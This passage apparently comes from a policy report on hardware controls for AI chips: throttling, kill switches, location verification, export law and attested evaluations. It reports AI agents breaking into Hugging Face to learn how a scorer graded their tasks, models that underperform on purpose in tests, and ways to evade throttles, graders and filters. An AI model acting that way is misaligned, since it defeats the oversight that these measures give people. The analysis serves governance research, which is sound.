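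A throttle therefore has to match the phase. Suppose a request normally takes one second to read and nine seconds to answer. At the deepest setting, the L2 delay would stretch the total from 10 seconds to about 46, while the smaller cache would stretch it to only about 14. Servers often mix both phases, so the team also varied the number of tokens that go through a multiplication together. Somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, the other three controls became more effective than the delay.

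Combining controls usually had a smaller effect than the product of their separate effects, because when one bottleneck already limits the chip, adding another tends to matter less. One exception was prompt processing, where a smaller L2 cache made the chip depend more on DRAM, so slowing the DRAM as well had an unusually large effect.

### Cost, speed and side effects

The controls add a negligible amount of circuitry to a chip with tens of billions of transistors, partly because they adapt mechanisms that processors already use for other purposes. The team counted flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. The cache-size control needs 5,120, the response-rate control 10,400, the delay control 10,680 and the shared-memory control none. The count leaves out the circuit that would check whether a command to throttle is genuine. A circuit of that kind takes up most of the space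 in Petrie's scattered security blocks.

Each control changes level in a single clock cycle, but the work takes longer to settle at its new speed. When the team cut resources in the middle of processing a prompt, the shared-memory control settled within about 5,000 cycles and the response-rate control within 5,000 to 7,000. The cache-size control took about 80,000 at its deepest setting, because data already in the closed part of the cache stays usable until other data replaces it. The study reports this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 million cycles a second, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds.

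To measure side effects, the team ran six other GPU programs, including scientific and graphics calculations. The four controls slowed most of them much less than they slowed the language models. The exception was a physics-style simulation that relies on shared memory. The shared-memory control slowed it too. But switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

This selectivity comes from how a program uses memory. Throttling could leave a weather model on the same chip unaffected, but it can't separate a harmful request from a harmless one, because both use the cache the same way. In the simulated token generation, 128 requests share each multiplication, so throttling the chip because of one user's request would also slow the other 127.

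All these speeds come from simulation, and nobody has yet built the throttle into a chip. The team used a real A100 only to measure how heavily the workloads used its parts. For the longest calculations, they simulated the first two billion instructions and scaled up the results, a shortcut they found accurate to within 5%. They expect newer GPUs with the same kinds of memory to behave similarly, but they did not simulate any.

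They also did not have an AI system try to evade the throttle. They argue that it would gain little by rewriting its code, since the software they tested already adapts to the hardware. It could switch to a smaller model, which they count as a success because a smaller model is less capable. But an owner with spare hardware can make up for the lost speed by using more chips, as with export limits, and throttling delays a single dangerous answer without preventing it.

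### What would set it off

The throttle needs a separate trigger to tell it when to act. The Princeton study treats detection as a separate research problem and suggests two possible sources for that trigger. A classifier on the chip could assess the model's behaviour, which would keep the whole process inside the hardware but depends on advances in interpretability. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed command from outside, but an AI system or a hostile owner might try to intercept or block it.

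An incident in July 2026 shows what such a judgment would have to be about. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how an automated scorer graded their tasks than to steal the answers.

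An agent that breaks into a company's servers generates tokens in the same way as one that tests those servers with permission. The agents differ in which servers they were allowed to access, and a chip has no counter that records this. A limit on total operations might stop the attack by chance, but it would also stop the permitted work.

A detector that reads the agents' text could do better, but because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate could make most of its flags false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. If the chip handles 128 requests at a time and any flag triggers the switch, about one batch in eight would trigger it, nearly always because of a harmless request.

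These numbers are a good reason to throttle a chip rather than shut it down. Halving its speed for a minute while somebody reviews a flagged request is a nuisance, whereas shutting it down would destroy the work of everybody using it. The Princeton team intends the throttle partly to give people time to investigate. They also present it as suitable when nobody can classify a threat as simply safe or unsafe. A throttle does allow a partial response, but somebody still has to decide how much suspicion justifies how large a slowdown, and when to restore full speed.

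The hardware's response time is therefore unlikely to be the most important factor. A throttle that takes full effect in 57 microseconds will help little if people need a day to notice an attack and agree on what it is.

### Who holds the switch

The possibility of a remote switch has already caused a diplomatic dispute. In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* says the alleged backdoor could act as a remote kill switch. NVIDIA replied in early August with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). By December, media reports suggested that China had blocked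 imports of the H20 because of the investigation, according to The National (2025).

Reber's NVIDIA post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that the company's GPUs have any such features and argues that they never should. Its main argument is that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. A hacker who gained control of it could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, some of which are dangerous if they suddenly lose power. The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read the messages it protected. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence made people distrust the systems that used it.

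Reber also objects to outside control in principle. He compares a kill switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealership keeps in case it decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He sees features such as remotely wiping a lost phone as different because they are optional and the user controls them.

The security argument is strong. Anyone who stole the key to a remote switch could stop every chip it controls, and the key becomes a more attractive target as the number of chips grows. The list of endangered equipment is less persuasive, since most proposals for hardware controls concern data-centre accelerators rather than the GPUs in scanners and cars. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also loose, because that device exposed people's communications, while an off-switch needs no access to users' data, although it does put their ability to work at risk. Much of the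 post objects to controls that operate without the user's knowledge and consent, and those objections would not apply to a switch that the manufacturer documents and the buyer agrees to.

How much the parking-brake objection matters depends on whom the switch is meant to restrain. If the danger is an AI system acting against its owner's wishes, the owner can control the switch, and Reber's complaint about outsiders does not apply. But somebody else must control it if the danger is the owner, for instance a government training a model it has promised not to train. The Princeton threat model includes both an AI system and a malicious human, so a design that fully addresses it would face the objection.

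American legislators have so far avoided kill switches. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, a bill mainly about checking where exported AI chips are, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. In June, Congressman Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the bill's text to the annual defence bill. Under one clause, the section does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

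Supporters of the bill use this clause to answer NVIDIA. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defines a kill switch as something that allows remote deactivation, distinguishes it from location checks that don't affect a chip's operation, and says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause only rules out reading the bill as an instruction to require them. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from building one, and it contains no general ban that would bind a later law.

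The clause has not satisfied Beijing either. Beijing objected in July to a plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Congress had not yet passed the package.

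### Sharing the switch

If neither the owner nor a single outsider is acceptable, several parties could share control of the switch. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", combining caps on operations with offline licensing and registries of chips. He also summarises Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

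Cryptography can enforce a vote among the holders of a switch. Each of the n holders has a separate key, and the chip obeys a message only if at least k holders have signed it. A thief must then steal k keys to forge a message, and any n − k + 1 holders can block one by refusing to sign. With five holders and a threshold of four, a thief needs four keys, but any two holders can block a message.

The effect of blocking a message depends on the kind of switch. The two holders who refuse to sign can shut down chips that need regular permission to continue, but they can keep chips running if those chips stop only on command. If an agreement between the United States and China required both governments to sign each message, either could halt the chips in both countries by refusing to renew permission. With a stop command, neither could halt the other's chips without its consent, even after catching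 it in a violation.

Shared keys protect against theft and against abuse by one holder, but the holders still need a reason to act. In Ramiah and colleagues' design, a cap on operations can serve as an automatic trigger, because the chip halts when its own count reaches the limit. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the holders would need evidence from the agents' messages and the servers the agents attacked, and would have to agree on what it meant while the agents were still running.

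## Checking where a chip is

Some rules about chips depend on which country the chip is in. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. Tavenner explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip sold abroad may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that someone could divert it at each sale. Location verification lets an outside party check where a chip is without relying on the owner's word.

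### Timing a reply

The leading method, ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. It works as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
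3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

If t is the round-trip time and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km at fibre speed and within 1,500 km at the vacuum speed of light. The larger figure is safer, since a radio link can be faster than glass fibre. The true distance is usually much shorter than either, because cables take detours, network equipment delays messages and the chip needs time to sign.

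Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100. It gives the example of a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. Hainan, the island at China's southern tip, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at light speed. A faster reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia, but an official looking for chips smuggled into China may not need to know that.

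Checking a chip's location is harder in South Korea because Seoul is less than 400 km from China's Shandong peninsula. A server in Seoul could rule out China only if the chip's reply came within about 2.5 milliseconds. Landmark servers therefore have to be close to the data centres they check, and somebody has to keep them secure.

### Looking nearer than the truth

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. A delay of 20 milliseconds adds 3,000 km to the maximum distance at light speed. But a smuggler needs the chip to look closer than it is. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, cannot answer a Singapore server in less than 30 milliseconds. The owner can't send the answer early either, because the chip has to sign a number that it has not yet received.

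A quick reply is thus strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply shows little about where it is, since the chip could be in Beijing or in Malaysia behind a congested network. A missing reply also shows little, since the owner may have hidden the chip, or it may be broken, switched off or still in its box.

This protection weakens if the verifier estimates distance from typical delays instead of the physical limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns about "dark fibre", spare cable that an owner can use to avoid the delays of ordinary internet traffic. Suppose a verifier assumes that messages cover only 100 km per millisecond because that is normal on the local network. If a message and its reply take 20 milliseconds for the round trip, the verifier would conclude that the chip is 1,000 km away, but over a direct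 fibre link it could be 2,000 km away.

According to IAPS, showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier than working out where it is with no prior information, which still involves unresolved difficulties. IAPS thinks the easier check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

Both depend on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip in Beijing and copies it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer can sign the challenge and reply quickly. The server will then mistake the computer's distance for the chip's. Without the key, the computer would have to forward the challenge to Beijing and wait for the answer, and the server would detect the delay.

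GPU fingerprinting could provide a second check on a chip's identity. Manufacturing variations make chips of the same model differ slightly, for instance in how fast particular circuits run, and software can measure some of these differences. But the measurements can drift with temperature and age, and an owner who controls the machine may be able to record them and play them back. A fingerprint is therefore better used alongside a secret key than in place of one.

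### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison of methods comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner's October 2026 article, an interview with Feldgoise about their study, covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. The last category includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks around it.

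The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some are also weak on verifiability or accuracy.

Figures from IAPS show why the most precise methods are not the most useful ones here:

| Method | Typical precision | Main difficulty |
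|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which may also be unavailable inside a data centre |
| Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 metres | The networks are insecure, and the chip typically needs an antenna |
| Pings | 10 to 1,000 km | Somebody has to run a network of secure landmark servers |

Video inspections have a similar weakness. The owner can stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out. A physical visit is harder to fake but takes a lot of labour.

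The CSET researchers compared the two methods that met their criteria, pings and physical inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. In each one, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This finding therefore holds across the range of inputs they varied, but it depends on the assumptions that all the scenarios share.

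The result is plausible because an inspector has to travel to each site and find the chips, whereas a server can ping a chip for almost nothing. IAPS estimates that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each.

Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations. If a chip was outside its intended location, or couldn't be confirmed to be inside it, officials would still have to investigate. Location checks would also make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Unlike a server, an inspector can look for a chip that has stopped responding.

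### How many chips smugglers have moved

The case for tracking chips depends partly on how many are smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain. American indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains undetected. For example, 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 200,000 if half the trade was hidden and 1 million if 90% was.

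Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and news reports. If the median is right, a little over half of the trade went undetected. If the upper figure is right, about four-fifths did.

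These numbers are not directly comparable with the 450,000, because an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Still, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is several times the roughly 100,000 H100s that a leading developer had in early 2025. Faisal reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers containing the company's chips into China.

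The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, currently relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. Feldgoise does not expect any system to stop smuggling completely. The aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, and a method can help do that even if it misses many individual chips.

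### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips that makes it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose among options such as pings and periodic on-site audits.

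Within the same year, the department would also have to issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location, would have to be reported too. The bill does not require a chip to stop working after a failed check.

Under the committee's version, the department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. These deadlines are longer than those in the original bill, which allowed 180 days for the first requirement and a year for the assessment. The original also obliged the department to require suitable stronger mechanisms, while the committee's version only allows it to do so. Rehman argues that the timetable is far too slow for the pace of AI development.

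Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move evidence before they arrive, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. This is a good argument about how to carry out audits but a weaker objection to the bill itself. As Rehman acknowledges, "periodic" does not necessarily mean at regular intervals, and the department could still order surprise visits.

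In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

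Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, and he said the company put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. But the demonstrations on H100s make the account easier to believe and weaken the association's claim that the technology is untested. They don't show whether the technology would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have reasons to cheat.

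Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. A system for reporting a chip's location could then also block the chip's use.

According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. In early December it was waiting to pass as part of the annual defence bill. The newest text of that bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. That text was still a draft without a bill number, so the Chip Security Act had not become law by that route.

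### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA has begun to require some tracking itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers see where their GPUs are across data centres, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

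The software appears to use some form of timing. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it combines server readings with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the records feed into BIS audits.

The requirement applies to neoclouds that buy openly, and a smuggler is unlikely to install the software. The requirement could still help find smuggled chips by revealing when some are missing. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 GPUs and only 8,000 report from its data centres, an auditor can ask about the other 2,000. This requires a reliable record of who bought which chips. IAPS recommends a central registry for this reason, and the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department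 to keep one.

### A permitted location and an unknown user

A chip can pass every location check while serving a customer whom the export rules are meant to exclude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Even perfect tracking would give the same location in both cases. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that is harder to maintain now that NVIDIA's software covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

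Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips if they could rent them. Someone in Shanghai can send a job to a data centre in Malaysia and get the results back without the chips leaving Malaysia. A ping measures how far the chip is from a landmark server, so it cannot show where the customer is.

The US government responded with a rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered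 in one of these places.

The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centres already above it have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. On the measure that US chip controls have used, an H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold would equal about 760 H100s.

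Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a company. The data centre needs a licence under this part of the rule if the company's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, but not if it is in Chicago. In both cases the chips are in the same building, answer pings equally fast, and could be running the same program. The difference is in company records, so somebody has to find out who owns the customer and whether it is renting for someone else.

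Faisal cites a report in The Information that NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before allocating any GPUs. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published the requirement. Such a list gives an investigator somewhere to start, but a Chinese company could appear under an intermediary's name.

Hardware could help enforce the outcome of such an investigation. A data centre could give each approved customer a cryptographic key and set its machines to reject jobs without a valid signature, but anyone who borrowed a customer's key would also pass the check.

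Some of the rule's other provisions still depend on location. It restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It also added requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Transactions with qualifying users headquartered in the United States are exempt. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

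IAPS argues that if exporters could show where their chips were, governments would have less reason to impose bans or licence requirements on whole countries. That argument is convincing for smuggling, where the chip's location is the violation. It is much weaker for renting, because a Malaysian data centre can prove that all its chips are in Malaysia and still rent them to a company that the rule restricts.

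Even a complete record of owners and customers would not show what the chips were used for. The remote-access rule could require a licence when a subsidiary of a Chinese company rents GPUs to forecast the weather, but not when an American company rents them to train a model that designs toxins.

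## Proving which software and model ran

Attestation can provide some of the information that location checks and customer lists leave out, and someone can check the signed report without visiting the machine or seeing the model's weights. The H100 was the first NVIDIA accelerator to support it, as part of confidential computing, which means running work inside a TEE. Cloud customers use it to protect their data from the company that owns the chips. A regulator would instead use it to check what that company is running.

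### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest from patents, the company's open-source driver code and the messages that pass between the software and an H100. Attestation on that chip works as follows:

1. At manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. Every chip has a different key, and NVIDIA signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
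2. When the chip starts up, permanent code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each piece then checks the next. This is called secure boot.
3. The chip hashes its firmware and mixes the result with its fused secret to derive another key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. A verifier, which is a program in a TEE on the computer's CPU, follows the chain of certificates from the signing key back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
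5. The verifier requests the report. This contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

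The signature shows that the hashes come from a genuine chip, but the verifier needs the reference list to know whether the hashes are correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the TEE, the freshness of the reference list and the vendor's attestation service. For example, if someone discovers a flaw in a firmware version, chips running that version will keep passing verification until NVIDIA changes the list or revokes a certificate.

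Outsiders also have trouble checking the design itself. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with the access a hostile operator would have. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do. They also found that some control information travels between the CPU and the GPU unencrypted, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

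### Adding the model to the report

The H100's report covers the firmware, configuration and driver, but not the AI model, whose weights reach the chip later as ordinary data. Software in the CPU's TEE therefore has to hash the model. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with an H100 and Intel TDX, which puts a whole virtual machine inside a TEE.

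Someone who wants an attested evaluation sends the system a request and a random challenge, which prevents the operator from passing off an old report as new. The software in the TEE hashes the model and the test data as it loads them, runs the evaluation using the GPU, and hashes the output. The CPU then signs a report that covers the software in the TEE, these hashes and the GPU's attestation. The same method works for fine-tuning a model, compressing it or holding a chat session. The reported overhead is less than 11% for common operations.

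Datasets too large for the TEE's memory stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change them partway through the job. The software therefore hashes each record when it reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, so the software combines the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order.

A verifier also has to know what the hashes refer to. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to provide reference values, such as the hash of an approved model.

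### From one chip to a rack

Gu's team had a server with eight H100s but could use confidential computing on only one at a time. As recently as April 2026, Ansari called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of TEEs for AI governance, because the largest training runs use many thousands of chips.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, removed part of this limitation. In a server with eight B300 GPUs, the operator can give a customer a protected group of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran work on a protected pair and also started two groups of four side by side, with valid attestations from both. But they found that customers could not attest the software that programs the switches between the GPUs, or the routing tables that determine where the data can go. Customers have to trust the operator for these, which is a bigger problem for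 a regulator because the operator may be the party under investigation.

The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to a full rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them form a single security domain. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform to offer this, and NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would still need nearly 1,400 of these racks, so someone would have to collect reports from all of them and check that the reports together cover the whole run.

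Confidential computing now has a small effect on speed if engineers configure the software well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection slowed well-configured language models by about 1% to 3% and training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. With standard software settings, the slowdown was 30% to 40%. Yin and Wang measured slowdowns of 13% to 27% when serving models, and in one test recovered more than half of the lost speed by changing a single setting. In both studies, the GPU's arithmetic ran at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from moving encrypted data. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, though they also published unfavorable results.

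### What a score of 92% would prove

Suppose a developer announces, "This model, with this hash, scored 92% on this safety test." The test consists of 500 requests for dangerous help, and the model gets a point for each refusal. The developer ran the test in a TEE and published the signed report.

| Part of the claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| It was this model | The hash of the weights file |
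| It was this test | The hashes of the test code and the 500 requests |
| The result was 92% | The hash of the output, signed along with the others |
| The program marked the answers correctly | People checking a sample of the answers |
| The test measures danger | Experts' judgment and evidence from outside the test |
| The model behaves the same way in use | Observation of the model after release |

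The hardware supports only the top three rows. To fake them, the developer would have to defeat the TEE, steal a signing key or break the cryptography. This evidence is useful because without it the public would have to trust the developer's claim that the model on sale is the one that was tested.

The marking program could still be wrong. If it looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", a model that apologises and then provides the complete protocol gets a point. The attestation would correctly show that the program ran as written. Some tests use another language model for marking. The report can include that model's hash too, but the hash doesn't show whether the model's marks were right.

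A score of 92% also means that the model did not refuse 40 requests. Its answers to them might contain nothing beyond a school textbook, or one might be a working recipe for a toxin. A biologist could tell the difference, but the score is the same either way.

A model may behave differently after the test. If the developer fine-tunes it, the hash of its weights changes, and a customer can detect this if the machine serving the model also provides attestations. But the developer could leave the weights alone and give the model new instructions, more time to reason or access to laboratory software. A verifier could require hashes of the instructions and tools as well, but somebody would still have to work out whether the changes made the old score irrelevant. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, even though its hash is the same in the test and in use. *Attestable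 Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that intentionally underperform in evaluations.

NVIDIA makes a similar point about its own product, which "does not certify a workload by itself".

### Prototypes and their costs

*Attestable Audits* describes a working prototype from the University of Cambridge. It addresses a common conflict in which the developer won't give the auditor the weights, and the auditor won't give the developer the questions in case the developer trains the model on them. The prototype's TEE first proves which software it is running. The developer and the auditor then send it their material encrypted, so neither can read the other's. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Afterwards, a user can talk to the model in a TEE that loads only weights with the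 right hash, and each reply comes with a report linking it to the score.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE that used only CPUs in this set-up. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with a TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 |
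| CPU without a TEE, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without a TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

The TEE therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary CPU cores and 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU that has no TEE.) At these rates, a test with 500 answers of 600 tokens each would cost about $17 and take 45 hours in the TEE, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. A developer could easily afford to run such a test once per model, but the TEE would be far too slow for a large model or a long test. Most of the difference comes from using CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the later measurements on Blackwell suggest it could be much lower.

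The prototype also includes a step that looks purely technical but involves a judgment. To save memory, the team compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. The TEE can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, and the protocol then lets a developer deploy the full model based on the compressed model's score. On the knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model, run on the GPU, scored 58.9%, though other settings also differed. People still have to decide whether the compressed model's safety score applies to the full model, because the attestation doesn't establish that.

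*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a narrower claim, that a particular safety filter checked an AI agent's answer. The researchers simulated 210 attempts at cheating, in which a developer altered the filter's code, the signed report or the answer, and the verification caught them all. Running inside a TEE made the steps they measured 25% to 38% slower, and each report took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much, but that was still only about 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

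Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. It caught 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer can also practise getting past the filter, because its code has to be public for the proof to work. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

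### Separate verifiers for facts and harm

Chandra and colleagues design their licensing scheme around this limitation. It is a mathematical model of how a community could govern an agent that affects it, such as one that distributes electricity on a city's grid. In each period, residents who want the agent to run and residents who want it stopped contribute units of a special currency. The support on each side is

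S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where the c's are the individual contributions. If five supporters give 4 units each, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. A single opponent who gives 36 units has a support of 36, despite having spent more than the other five combined. The formula is meant to make the number of people count for more than their wealth.

The agent may run if support for it reaches a minimum level and exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, and if the agent is within limits that outside safety evaluators have certified. The authority then signs a compute licence that names the model and sets a budget, a time period and a policy. The budget grows with the lead, up to a ceiling that the evaluators set and no contribution can raise. A guarantee processor enforces the budget.

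After the run, the fact verifier uses attestation to establish which model ran, how much computation it used, and whether it stayed in its sandbox (an isolated part of the system) and used only approved tools. The harm verifier needs an audit or something like a court, and anyone who disputes its finding can appeal to a slower, more trusted process. If the finding of harm stands, the deployer loses a bond it paid in advance, and the money goes to the agent's opponents who were found to have been harmed.

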